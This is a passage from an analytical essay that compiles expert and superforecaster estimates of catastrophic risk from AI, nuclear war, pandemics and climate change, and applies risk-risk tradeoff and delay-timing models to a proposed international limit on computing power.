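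The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. On one question, the panel's superforecasters were more worried than the experts. They gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent.

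Two other studies by the institute cover nuclear war and pandemics. In 2024, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. In 2025, biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at about 0.3 per cent a year.

### Why climate change has so few estimates

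The tournament included a question about how much the world would warm, but none about how likely climate change was to kill a tenth of humanity. Its definition of a catastrophe would have suited climate change badly, because climate change could kill a very large number of people over a century without killing 10 per cent of humanity in any five years. It could also kill people by causing other disasters. If a drought started a nuclear war, forecasters would probably attribute the deaths to nuclear war.

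Climate scientists usually estimate physical changes rather than the chance of social collapse. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme expected the world to warm by about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, though the actual figure could be higher or lower. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 2 to 5°C, which leaves up to a 10 per cent chance that the warming would fall outside that range.

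Researchers have studied where people could live under extreme warming more than whether they would survive it. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that with about 7°C of warming, a few places would at times become so hot and humid that people could not cool themselves by sweating. At 11 to 12°C, such places would include most of the land where people now live. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues estimated that if emissions and population both grew quickly, about 2 billion people could live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. They argued that scientists had neglected the worst cases, including how warming could combine with war and famine, but they did not estimate the probability of extinction.

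Ord's 1 in 1,000 is therefore one of very few figures available. When the researcher John Halstead modelled direct extinction from climate change in 2022, he struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. The two figures may be consistent, because Ord's also covers a collapse without extinction and dangers that nobody has thought of, though these are the hardest parts to estimate.

### The estimates side by side

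All the figures below are percentages, and all except Ord's and Halstead's are medians. A dash means that the source gives no comparable figure.

| Source | Event | By when | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Climate change | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13 | 4 | 0.8 | – | 9.05 |
| Tournament, experts (2022) | Same | 2100 | 12 | 8 | 3 | – | 20 |
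| Tournament, superforecasters (2022) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38 | 0.074 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| Tournament, experts (2022) | Same | 2100 | 3 | 0.55 | 1 | – | 6 |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Halstead (2022) | Direct extinction | No date | – | – | – | Under 0.001 | – |
| AI Impacts survey (December 2024) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 10 | – | – | – | – |
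| Institute's AI panel, experts, slow progress (2026) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| Institute's AI panel, experts, rapid progress (2026) | Same | 2100 | 10 | – | – | – | 15 |
| Nuclear experts (2024) | Over 10 million deaths | 2045 | – | 5 | – | – | – |
| Biosecurity experts (2025) | Over 100,000 deaths in a human-caused epidemic | Each year | – | – | 0.3 | – | – |

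The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their median forecasts imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The experts considered AI more likely than nuclear war to cause either outcome, by a factor of 1.5 for catastrophe and more than five for extinction.

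The medians in the table don't show the most extreme disagreement. In 2023 the organisers of the tournament brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the worried. More recently, a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, while others called it low or said that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

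### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their record gives no general reason to prefer one group's view of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, and that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on several standard tests. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

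Later forecasts have also been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet validated the proof.

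The researchers who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction or disempowerment therefore expected slower progress than has occurred. They might give a higher figure today, since the 2026 panel thinks rapid progress is much more dangerous. But forecasters who misjudge test scores can still be right about extinction. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so capable systems don't always change the world as quickly as their test scores suggest.

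### The missing number

No published survey appears to ask how much any of these risks would change if governments restricted computing power. The 2026 panel comes closest, because a strict limit would presumably slow AI down. It also gives a hint about the other risks. The median expert attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario, which leaves roughly this much for everything else by 2100:

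slow progress: 2 ÷ 0.30 − 2 ≈ 5 per cent

rapid progress: 15 − 10 = 5 per cent

Medians can't strictly be combined like this, but the experts don't seem to think that slower AI would make other catastrophes much more likely. However, they were imagining a world in which AI happened to progress slowly, not one in which inspectors had turned off university clusters or one country was threatening to bomb another's data centres.

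Two surveys included related questions, but neither measured how much a compute limit would reduce AI risk. The 272 experts also estimated AI risks on the assumption that society adopted cost-effective safeguards. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the estimates for all 24 risks fell but stayed above 5 per cent. These estimates are for safeguards in general, not for a compute limit. AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. A faster pace and a slower pace were each chosen by 34 per cent, but AI Impacts didn't ask how much safer a slower pace would be.

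The existing estimates also assume some future regulation, though how much is unknown. The 2026 panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to curb AI. If so, their low risk estimates would be a poor argument against curbing it.

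Forecasters can estimate how much a policy would change a risk. The nuclear experts in the 2024 study thought a package of six measures, including better crisis communications, would roughly halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The biosecurity experts thought the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if language models matched top virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fall back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards on the models and screening of DNA orders. A similar study could give forecasters the text of MIRI's draft treaty and ask them to estimate the chances of an AI catastrophe, a nuclear war and a severe pandemic by 2100, with and without the treaty in force.

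## Methods for weighing one existential risk against another

A government that wants to limit computing power has to weigh a fall in one risk against possible rises in others. Lawyers and economists have developed methods for doing this with everyday dangers such as pesticides and car crashes. Applied to a compute limit, these methods suggest that the loss of simulations would probably not cancel out a substantial fall in AI risk. They also suggest that the same limit could make human extinction less likely and a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

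### Target risks and countervailing risks

Graham and Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* distinguishes the target risk, which officials set out to reduce, from countervailing risks, which they add in the process. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives the example of airbags in American cars. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment.) Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 lives saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five lives saved for each death.

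Wiener rejects "do no harm" as a rule for such cases because it would forbid nearly every medicine, and rejects ignoring side effects because that would permit cures that do more harm than the disease. Wiener argues that regulators should instead look for the policy whose reduction in the target risk most exceeds the countervailing risk it adds. Analysis also takes time and money, so they should stop when these would outweigh the harm from the mistakes that further study could prevent.

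Some choices reduce one risk only by increasing another. Weaker airbags kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could protect both groups better, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" option. If MIRI's treaty allowed unmonitored clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 16, university laboratories would benefit, but secret training would become easier. A cheap instrument that could reliably distinguish a simulation from a training run would be risk-superior, because inspectors could leave scientists alone without missing more violations.

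Wiener thinks governments tend to neglect countervailing risks, partly because each agency specialises. An agency responsible for preventing superintelligence would take the blame for a secret training run, but probably not for a bad cyclone forecast. Under MIRI's draft, the body that could order a computer shut down has no responsibility for weather or public health. Giving weather and health agencies a formal say in shutdown decisions would partly correct this neglect.

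### Baum's study of nuclear explosives and asteroids

In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Seth Baum (2019) applies this method to a problem close to the one that compute limits raise. He asks whether a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would make the world safer. He considers how the programme would change the risk of a collision and the risk of violent conflict, and then compares the changes.

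For collisions, he counts only the benefit that nuclear explosives would add to other methods. This added benefit may matter only for the largest and most imminent threats, which are very rare but very destructive. For conflict, he considers whether the programme would hinder nuclear disarmament and whether somebody might use the explosives in a war.

Baum could not reliably quantify the effect on conflict, and even its direction is uncertain. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also make one less likely by deterring attacks. He therefore reaches no definite conclusion. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he judges, with low confidence, that the programme would increase total risk.

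A compute limit is harder to assess than the case Baum studied. Asteroid risk is perhaps the best measured of all global catastrophic risks, so Baum had fairly good numbers for one side of his comparison. For a compute limit, the estimates on both sides depend on opinion. The method can still show which unknowns matter most, and one of them, as in Baum's study, is the effect on war.

### A break-even test

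To a first approximation, a limit on computing power lowers total risk when:

f × A > (s₁ × R₁ + s₂ × R₂ + …) + e

A is the risk from AI, and f is the share of it that the limit removes. Each R is another risk, such as nuclear war, and each s is the proportion by which that risk rises because scientists lose computing power. The last term, e, is the risk that enforcement adds, mainly through war.

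Suppose that a limit removes a tenth of AI risk, that enforcement adds nothing, and that lost computing raises every other risk by the same proportion. The limit then breaks even when:

s = f × A ÷ (R₁ + R₂ + …)

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a low set of estimates, from its superforecasters, and a high set, from its experts. For extinction by 2100, the calculations are:

superforecasters: 0.1 × 0.38 ÷ (0.074 + 0.01) ≈ 45 per cent

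experts: 0.1 × 3 ÷ (0.55 + 1) ≈ 19 per cent

So by the experts' figures, the limit would do more harm than good only if lost computing made nuclear war and engineered pandemics more than 19 per cent likelier to cause extinction. The table repeats the calculation for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Its last column assumes that only nuclear risk rises.

| Event and forecasters | Fall in AI risk, percentage points | Nuclear and pathogen risk, per cent | Break-even rise in both | Break-even rise in nuclear risk alone |
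|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.038 | 0.084 | 45% | 51% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.3 | 1.55 | 19% | 55% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.213 | 4.8 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 1.2 | 11 | 11% | 15% |

The tournament did not cover climate change. Adding Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent for it lowers the break-even point for extinction to 21 per cent for the superforecasters and 18 per cent for the experts.

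The real value of s is probably well below these figures. For example, suppose the United States would be 10 percentage points more likely to resume nuclear testing without good simulations, and that testing would raise the risk of nuclear war by a tenth. Nuclear risk would then rise by 1 per cent. For pandemics, s could even be negative, since a limit might remove tools for designing pathogens as well as drugs.

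The break-even test requires less knowledge than a forecast does, although all these probabilities are guesses and calculating with them doesn't make them more reliable. Someone who is confident that lost simulations would raise other risks by less than 4 per cent doesn't need to choose between the superforecasters and the experts, because the limit passes the test in all four rows.

The value of f is a more serious problem, because no survey has measured it. If the limit removed only 1 per cent of AI risk, every break-even point would be a tenth as high, and the limit would fail the superforecasters' test for catastrophes if it raised nuclear and pathogen risk by 1 per cent. If a pause let companies stockpile chips for a dangerous burst of progress later, f could be negative, and the limit would fail even if it did no harm to science.

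Disagreement about A matters almost as much. In the tournament's 2023 follow-up, the AI sceptics put A at 0.12 per cent and the worried group put it at 20 per cent. With the experts' figures for the other risks, the break-even point would be under 1 per cent for the sceptics and about 130 per cent for the worried group, a larger difference than any dispute about the value of climate models could produce.

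The test also treats the risks as separate, although one disaster can cause another. Forecasters who counted an AI-designed pandemic under both AI and pathogens would inflate both sides of the comparison. Analysts could avoid this by asking about combinations of events, such as a nuclear war that follows a failed harvest, but forecasters would then have more questions to answer and even less evidence for each.

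Another kind of dependence matters only to people who are very pessimistic about AI. Humanity has to survive every risk, so its chance of surviving is roughly:

(1 − A) × (1 − R)

If A is 95 per cent, adding one percentage point to R lowers the chance of survival by only 0.05 points, because AI would probably have killed everyone anyway. Someone with Yudkowsky's views can therefore reasonably give little weight to lost simulations. At the experts' 3 per cent, the chance of survival falls by 0.97 points, so the correction is negligible.

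### Adding the risk of war

Enforcement could change the result much more than lost simulations. Suppose that a treaty creates a 3 per cent chance of an attack on a rival's data centre by 2100, and that one in ten such attacks leads to a nuclear catastrophe:

e = 3 per cent × 0.1 = 0.3 percentage points

That exceeds the 0.213 points that the limit would take off the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the treaty would make a catastrophe more likely overall. But it would make extinction less likely, because by their forecasts only about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. Enforcement would therefore add less than 0.006 points of extinction risk, while the limit would remove 0.038.

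Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that humanity survives. In this example, the treaty adds about 3.7 units of risk of such a catastrophe for every unit of extinction risk it removes. If the catastrophe killed 800 million people, extinction would kill about ten times as many, so even someone who cared only about people alive today should support the treaty. If a nuclear war and the famine after it killed 3 billion, extinction would kill fewer than three times as many, so the same person should oppose the treaty. Anyone who also cares about future generations would probably support it in both cases.

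These figures are invented, and e could be negative. MIRI's drafters expect a halt to make war less likely by ending the race for superintelligence. The example mainly shows that a small chance of escalation can outweigh all the effects on science.

Some people would reject this kind of calculation even if the numbers were right. An attack on a data centre would kill particular people, such as the technicians inside, to prevent a disaster that might never have happened. Many moral traditions treat killing someone as worse than failing to prevent a death, so the lives saved would not simply offset the deaths caused. The same principle counts against AI developers, who expose billions of people to a danger without asking them, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

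Governments could respect such duties by first ruling out some acts, then using the test to choose among the rest. For instance, they might refuse to attack sites near homes or to turn off a country's only weather computer. A ban on causing any harm would go too far, for the reason Wiener gives about medicine.

### What a year of delay costs

The test so far covers the whole period to 2100 and leaves out what advanced AI could do about other dangers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up over time, from step risks, which come from making a transition, such as turning on the first superintelligence. Waiting doesn't increase a step risk. If a safe superintelligence could end the state risks, each year of delay would add a year of exposure to them.

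Under that assumption, the longest delay worth accepting is:

risk removed ÷ yearly hazard

The tournament's forecasts covered about 78 years. By the experts' figures for extinction, a limit that removed a tenth of AI risk would justify a delay of:

yearly hazard: 1.55 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.02 percentage points

0.3 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 15 years

The superforecasters' figures give 35 years for extinction, because the superforecasters think the other risks are so small. For catastrophes, the answers are about three and a half years for the superforecasters and eight and a half for the experts. All four answers would double if superintelligence could remove only half of the other risks. A delay of several decades, which MIRI's drafters think may be necessary, would have to remove much more than a tenth of AI risk to pass the test for catastrophes.

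A fixed reduction is unrealistic, however, because safety research should remove more risk the longer it continues. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, works out when to stop waiting. If h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and AI risk falls at a rate r, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is highest when the remaining AI risk is:

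h ÷ (h + r)

Delaying the launch of an AI system reduces overall risk only while each year of waiting removes more risk from AI than it adds from other causes. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1 per cent. If AI risk starts at 10 per cent, that takes around 22 years. If the background risk never disappears, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because never launching means certain extinction in the very long run.

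Individual governments may not wait that long, because they care most about their own survival. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch an AI once the risk from it fell to about 9 per cent. Binder points out that better safety methods could then backfire. If they cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the government would go ahead, although humanity as a whole would be better off waiting. A limit on computing power could prevent this if it applied to that government too.

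### How the answer changes if only living people count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much less patient conclusion because he asks what is best for people alive today. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he assumes that superintelligence could cure both. The average person would then have 1,400 years left to live instead of 40. If the only choice were between launching immediately and never launching, people's life expectancy would be higher with a launch unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded:

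1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 per cent

Most governments would also have the option of waiting. If p is the AI risk today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, and m₁ is the later one of 1 in 1,400, Bostrom finds that the best delay is:

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

The table uses this formula and Binder's rule, both assuming that AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The background risk in Binder's rule is again 0.1 per cent a year.

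| AI risk today | Best delay for humanity's survival (Binder) | Best delay for people alive today (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | None |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 38 years | 9 years |

The answers differ because each year of waiting carries a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction but a 2.5 per cent chance of death for the average person. In Bostrom's model, the main harm of delay is therefore people dying of ordinary causes, and the danger of nuclear war or a pandemic hardly matters. His result also depends on an optimistic view of medicine. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years each, launching it immediately would be better than never launching it only if the risk were below a third.

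Bostrom doesn't claim that only living people matter. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned to analyse existential risk but left it out because the text was getting too long. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, the relevant column of the table is therefore the middle one, not the right-hand one.

Even among living people, a delay would affect some much more than others. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a shorter delay. Losing weather forecasts or pandemic research could also hurt poor people most. An Indian farmer who depends on a monsoon forecast would have no seat on the council that MIRI proposes, and may not be among the first to receive treatments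 for ageing.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The comparison works for the probabilities but not for consent, because a patient decides for herself, while the developer of a superintelligence would decide for everyone, including healthy young people who would rather wait.

### Timing a pause and keeping it temporary

A strict compute cap may pause AI development too early. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then test that system directly. In his models, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. A cap at a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute would stop developers long before that point, giving them more time for research but only on weaker systems.

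This argument assumes that developers could stop at the right moment and keep the system contained. If they couldn't, an early halt would be safer. A compromise would be to register chips and build the monitoring equipment now, so that governments could impose a strict limit quickly if they needed one.

A limit on computing power also keeps options open. Governments could lift it after a few years if AI turned out to be safer than they feared, but nobody could reverse a launch that went wrong. Economists call the benefit of waiting for better information "option value". In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system repeatedly as it gets safer, and the best policy is to launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

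The option has value only if governments would later lift the limit. One of the many risks of a pause that Bostrom lists is that a short moratorium becomes permanent. He considers this especially likely under a strict worldwide agreement, since no country could continue development and show that it was safe. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. An expiry date would make the limit less likely to become permanent, but could make the jump worse if governments let chips accumulate.

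Restricting computing power may also cause losses that are hard to reverse. Weapons laboratories could lose the staff who understand their simulation codes, and chip factories can't restart quickly after sitting idle for years. A treaty that reduced these losses would preserve more options, though keeping factories ready would also make it easier for a country to break out of the agreement.

### Models of growth and risk

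Economists have also asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive means more. Society should therefore use AI until:

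value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10. The time the left-hand side takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, at a rate economists also consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. With a yearly risk of 2 per cent, they should not start.

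Jones calls the 1 and 2 per cent figures "completely made up", so the model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter but not for setting policy. It also leaves out other existential risks, so if AI could reduce the danger of nuclear war, people should accept more AI risk than the model implies.

Like Bostrom, Jones finds that longer lives can justify much larger risks than wealth can. In a second version of the model, where the risk comes all at once, people who get quickly diminishing benefits from extra money should accept an existential risk of up to 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept a risk of up to 29 per cent.

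Small technical details can change such results. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he added a note that the code behind his table of best pauses contained an error. With the error corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a more general argument against slowing down. It starts with a model in which the yearly risk depends on the level of technology. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across levels. If humanity needs 50 years to get through a period with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total is about 5 per cent, but at twice the speed it is about 2.5 per cent. Stopping leaves people exposed to whatever dangers already exist.

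*Existential Risk and Growth* models a government that can give up some consumption for safety. Richer societies can afford to give up more, so risk may rise at first and later fall as the economy grows. The December 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't refute the case for a compute limit, because it applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. AI may be like this if researchers need a certain number of years to learn how to control it. The basic model also covers only state risks. If each new technology carries a one-off risk, reaching it sooner brings the danger forward without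 changing its size.

A comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relays Carl Shulman's objection that an earlier version treats safety policy as a single decision made for the whole world, when rival countries compete. Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, argues that stagnation might be better if a much more dangerous period lies ahead. For example, if a transition carried a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a world that stopped at a risk of 0.01 per cent a year would take more than 2,000 years to face the same total risk.

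### The value of the chips that science would lose

All these calculations depend on how much protection the lost computing would have provided. The relevant measure is marginal value, the benefit from the particular computing work that scientists would have to give up. The total value of scientific supercomputers is a poor guide because few proposals would take them all away. A weather service that lost a tenth of its chips would presumably cancel its least useful experiments and keep forecasting storms.

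Wiener makes a similar point about workers who remove asbestos. The clean-up adds only the difference between the danger of that job and the danger of the job the workers would otherwise have had. Likewise, a climate group loses only the difference between the simulation it wanted and what it could still do, perhaps on a coarser grid or with ordinary processors.

This difference can be small. If a climate model's errors fall by 13.5 per cent for each doubling of computation, the trend that Colfescu and colleagues found, a centre that lost a fifth of its computing would have about 5 per cent larger errors:

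(1 ÷ 0.8)^0.21 ≈ 1.05

If a tenth of the existential risk from climate change depended on those errors, s would be about 0.5 per cent. That fraction is a guess, and probably a high one, since governments already have good reasons to cut emissions.

The loss can also be sudden. The 1.25 km version of ICON needs at least 2,048 chips to fit in memory, so a group cut from 2,100 chips to 2,000 could no longer run it at all. Limits on the connections between chips could have the same effect, even if the group kept every chip. A treaty should therefore protect a few complete machines rather than leave every centre with a slightly inadequate one.

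The rule for allocating chips can matter more than the size of the cut. Suppose that AI companies use 95 per cent of the world's advanced chips and scientists use 5 per cent, and that a treaty removes a fifth of the total:

| Allocation rule | Scientists' chips, from 5 before | AI companies' chips, from 95 before |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses a fifth | 4 | 76 |
| The highest bidder gets the chips | Perhaps 1 | 79 |
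| Science keeps its chips | 5 | 75 |
| Science gets twice as many | 10 | 70 |

The total is 80 in every row, but s could be positive, zero or negative. An auction would hurt science most, especially weather services in poor countries. Protecting science would take little computing power, since even the El Capitan supercomputer is tiny compared with the largest AI sites.

More chips would help only where computing is the bottleneck, as in storm-scale climate models and simulations of burning cities. They would do little for asteroid detection or vaccines waiting for clinical trials. A government that wanted to reduce risk should therefore compare what one more chip would achieve in each field with what the same money would achieve there if spent on something else.

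Directing chips this way is a form of differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. A cap on AI training combined with extra computing for climate and pandemic research would follow the same logic. It could be risk-superior in Wiener's sense, because it might reduce AI risk and other risks at the same time.

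It is hard to decide which uses are protective, because warhead simulations and genome models can each lower some dangers and raise others. Generous exemptions would also attract people who wanted the chips for something else. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where outsiders would have less oversight. An exemption for science would need regular inspections for the same reason, and officials would have to review it as the research changed.
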